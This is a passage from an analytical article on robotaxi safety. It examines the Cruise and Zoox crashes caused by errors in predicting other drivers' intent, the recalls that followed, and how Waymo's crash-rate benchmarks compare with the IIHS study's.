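| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 9 m | 13 m | 0 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 13 m | 18 m | 0 |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 23 m | 30 m | 26 mph |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 29 m | 37 m | 34 mph |

If the robotaxi detects its error 20 metres from the other car, it can stop in time at 30 mph, but at 40 mph it would hit the car at 26 mph. At higher speeds it also travels farther while waiting for better evidence. In half a second it covers 5.6 metres at 25 mph and 8.9 metres at 40 mph.

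It is unclear from the report whether the software's prediction was wrong only above 40 mph. A car creeps out of a driveway the same way on slower roads, so the software may well have made the same mistake there and had room to recover.

Zoox paused all its driverless cars. Two days later it let them back onto roads with speed limits below 40 mph. By 17 April, nine days after the crash, it had updated all its vehicles on public roads, compared with the 33 days Cruise had taken.

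### What the two errors have in common, and what the companies left out

Cruise's software wrongly predicted that a driver would obey a lane rule. Zoox's predicted that a driver would move into the robotaxi's path, but the driver yielded. Programming the software to predict riskier driving might have helped Cruise in San Francisco, but it would not have helped Zoox in Las Vegas.

In both cases, though, the software acted on one forecast of what the driver would do. A planner that considers several possible intents before it commits, as Hubmann's did in simulation, might have slowed in its lane in Las Vegas until the other car pulled out or stopped. In San Francisco, it would have needed to do this before entering the oncoming lanes.

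Companies write these reports themselves, and both omit details an engineer would want, including the probability the software assigned to each possible move, the distance between the cars when it chose one, and the robotaxi's speed on impact. Neither explains what changed in the software. Cruise writes that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision, but it gives no results for other situations, and a change that fixes one crash can cause errors elsewhere. On the form, Cruise marked the cause as not reported.

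Some of the missing facts came out through the press. Shepardson reported that there were injuries in the Cruise crash, which Cruise's report omits, and that the Zoox robotaxi steered to the right, which Zoox's report omits. The low-speed collision between Talos and Skynet is better documented than either of these crashes because the MIT and Cornell teams compared the logs of both cars in 2007.

Cruise and NHTSA also disagreed about whether Cruise had to file the report. Cruise called it voluntary. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public, and that Cruise agreed in deference to the agency. NHTSA told Reuters that the law required the filing.

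A more serious omission came after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The company stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Cruise had failed to report the crash fully, and NHTSA later agreed a consent order with the company, according to *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026).

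### Recalls in 2026

Robotaxi recalls in 2026 mostly concerned unusual scenes rather than other drivers' intent. Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Zoox recalled its fleet after a car apparently drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*).

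In November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. That case is the closest to the earlier ones because the car had to follow what a person wanted it to do, although the officer was giving an instruction and drivers at a junction usually don't.

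These reports contain no similar recall, but that is weak evidence that intent errors have stopped. Cruise described its fix as part of its normal software releases and filed a report only after talking to NHTSA. A company may correct many prediction errors without disclosing them if they cause no crash.

### Waymo's record by type of crash

Crash rates reflect errors that no recall describes. Waymo publishes the largest record, covering 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The next table splits most of these crashes by type.

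| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its overall results and calculates the intervals for its rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events. This method gives a range of 8.4 to 24.7 for the 15 intersection crashes. If the expected figure of 404 is right, that corresponds to a reduction of 94 to 98 per cent. The reduction is similar for intersection crashes that set off an airbag, with 12 against an expected 241.

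Kusano and other Waymo researchers published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a journal. It covers 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was also in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

As a result, intersection collisions make up only 8 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 39 per cent of those expected from human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's are rear-end crashes. The 96 per cent reduction covers intersections both with and without traffic lights, because Waymo's crash types do not separate the two. The reduction at unsignalised intersections alone could be larger or smaller.

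### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The expected figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and then make two adjustments.

The first allows for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. If the police recorded 3 injury crashes per million miles, the adjusted rate would be 3 / (1 − 0.32) = 4.4 per million miles. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

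The other adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose a city has 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If human drivers do 20 per cent of their miles in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70 per cent of theirs there, the right benchmark for them is 4.8, because they drive a larger share of their miles on the more dangerous streets.

For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA. It excludes those in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records would not count such a car as one of the vehicles involved.

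### The dispute over the benchmark

The most useful check comes from Teoh and colleagues at an insurer-funded institute, who built their own comparison. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22 per cent), 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, and their rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

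Waymo's rate of collisions in which one car hit another side-on or at an angle was 61 per cent lower, a rate ratio of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.59). This reduction is clear, but much smaller than Waymo's 96 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries, classified crashes by angle of impact instead of by location, and covered only the earlier miles. But the two studies also give different estimates of how often human drivers crash. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

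| Place | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| All places in each study | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's figure better matches the driving its cars do, but it relies on more modelling.

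The choice of human crash rates affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it has one. Against the lower human rates in the last column, Waymo's cars would still have 55 per cent fewer injury crashes overall and 47 per cent fewer in San Francisco. That comparison is unfavourable to Waymo because it counts even minor alleged injuries in Waymo's crashes but only police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes.

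Austin was the exception in the IIHS study, with a crash rate 3 per cent above that of human drivers. This figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, too little driving to show a difference either way.

Empty cars are another source of dispute. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human drivers' more severe crashes but in 28 per cent of the driverless cars'. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with somebody inside, so Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap.

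Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82 per cent less common than in the benchmark. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but the injury figures still make Waymo's cars look somewhat safer than they are.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo responds that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis either with all drivers or with sober, attentive ones. Neither study adjusts for the time of day, and Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

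### Crashes that other drivers start

Many things besides intent inference affect these rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted. It was standing still before 28 of them. We can learn little about whether a robotaxi's software can predict a driver at a junction from a crash in which another car hits it from behind while it is stationary.

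The same pattern appears in the crossing collisions that matter most here. In crashes between two cars going straight on along crossing roads, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary at impact in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human-driven cars. When one car turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. The counts do not show whether the driverless car stopped because it detected the other car approaching or had stopped somewhere awkward.

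Jang also found that crashes in which one car turns across another's path, such as the typical unprotected left turn, make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. A language model sorted the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and there was no independent record to check how well it recognised this type. When Jang counts every collision with another vehicle in which either vehicle turned left or made a U-turn, the ratio is 0.57 to 0.76, but the difference disappears after adjusting the human crashes to match the places where driverless cars operate.

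The descriptions are a problem because the operators write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model reached that conclusion from the text for only seven of them. Companies had also redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read.

*Autonomous Vehicles* analyzes 12 early crashes and attributes only one to the autonomous car, which wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. In most of the others, the human driver had expected the autonomous car to behave differently.

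### Good prediction or caution

Crash counts allow a rough test of whether Waymo's cars do more than follow the rules. When two cars collide and one driver is at fault, the benchmark includes both cars, so about half of the cars in it had drivers who did nothing wrong. If robotaxis never caused a collision at an intersection, but met other drivers' mistakes as often as people do and were no better at avoiding them, they would still have about half of the expected 404 injury crashes, or 202, compared with the 15 that Waymo's cars had.

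If the benchmark were two and a half times too high, as the lower rates in the IIHS study might suggest, such a robotaxi would have about 80. Waymo's cars therefore seem to avoid most of the injury crashes that other drivers would otherwise cause. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

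The IIHS figures give weaker support. The interval for side-on and angle collisions, 0.26 to 0.59, includes 0.5, so the figures are compatible with a car that causes no such crashes and is average at avoiding those caused by others. Early braking could explain the larger reduction in injuries, because it makes a crash milder even when it cannot prevent it.

However, a car can also avoid other drivers' mistakes without predicting them well, by reacting faster than a person or by driving slowly and keeping so much distance that a wrong prediction rarely matters. In an invented example, one robotaxi misjudges a driver in 1 of every 1,000 encounters but leaves enough room to stop in 999 of every 1,000 such cases. Another misjudges a driver in 1 of every 100,000 encounters but leaves so little room that it crashes in 1 of every 10 such cases. Both crash once in a million encounters, although the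 second misjudges drivers a hundredth as often.

Data on how long each car waits at junctions, which gaps in traffic it rejects and how often other drivers brake for it would help to tell the two apart. Waymo's downloadable data include crashes and miles but none of these measures. Crash counts also omit standoffs without contact, such as the one between three robotaxis in Austin.

Caution could also lead to more rear-end crashes, as people suspected of Google's cars in 2015. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often per mile than cars driven by humans in the same areas, although the interval for the ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes no difference. If Waymo's cars brake too readily, this has not caused them to be rear-ended more often than other cars. But of the crash types in the first Waymo table, this is the one Waymo has reduced least, and the one its own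 good driving can do least to prevent.

### Other operators

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing the miles driven, and only Waymo publishes enough data for a detailed comparison. The figures available for Cruise are partial and come from San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares about one million driverless miles from Waymo with roughly three quarters of a million from Cruise, and finds that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. Both totals are small, and neither counts intersections separately.

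Teoh and colleagues could compare the two companies only by the kinds of crashes they had. The table covers crashes that happened with no human driver in the car and that people might have reported to the police.

| Share of the company's crashes | Cruise (41 crashes) | Waymo (64 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Side-on or at an angle | 41% | 36% |
| Rear-end | 17% | 30% |
| Robotaxi standing still beforehand | 32% | 44% |
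| Robotaxi possibly or probably the main contributor | 22% | 16% |
| On roads with a limit of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |

Cruise's cars were moving more often when they crashed and may have been at fault more often, but with so few crashes the difference between 22 and 16 per cent could be due to chance. Cruise also drove mostly in San Francisco, on slower streets. The table cannot show whether Cruise's software was worse at predicting other drivers.

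The same data include ten Zoox crashes that people would possibly have reported, counting those with a human supervisor. Zoox has no published mileage, so we can't calculate a rate for these crashes or for its one known intent error. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.
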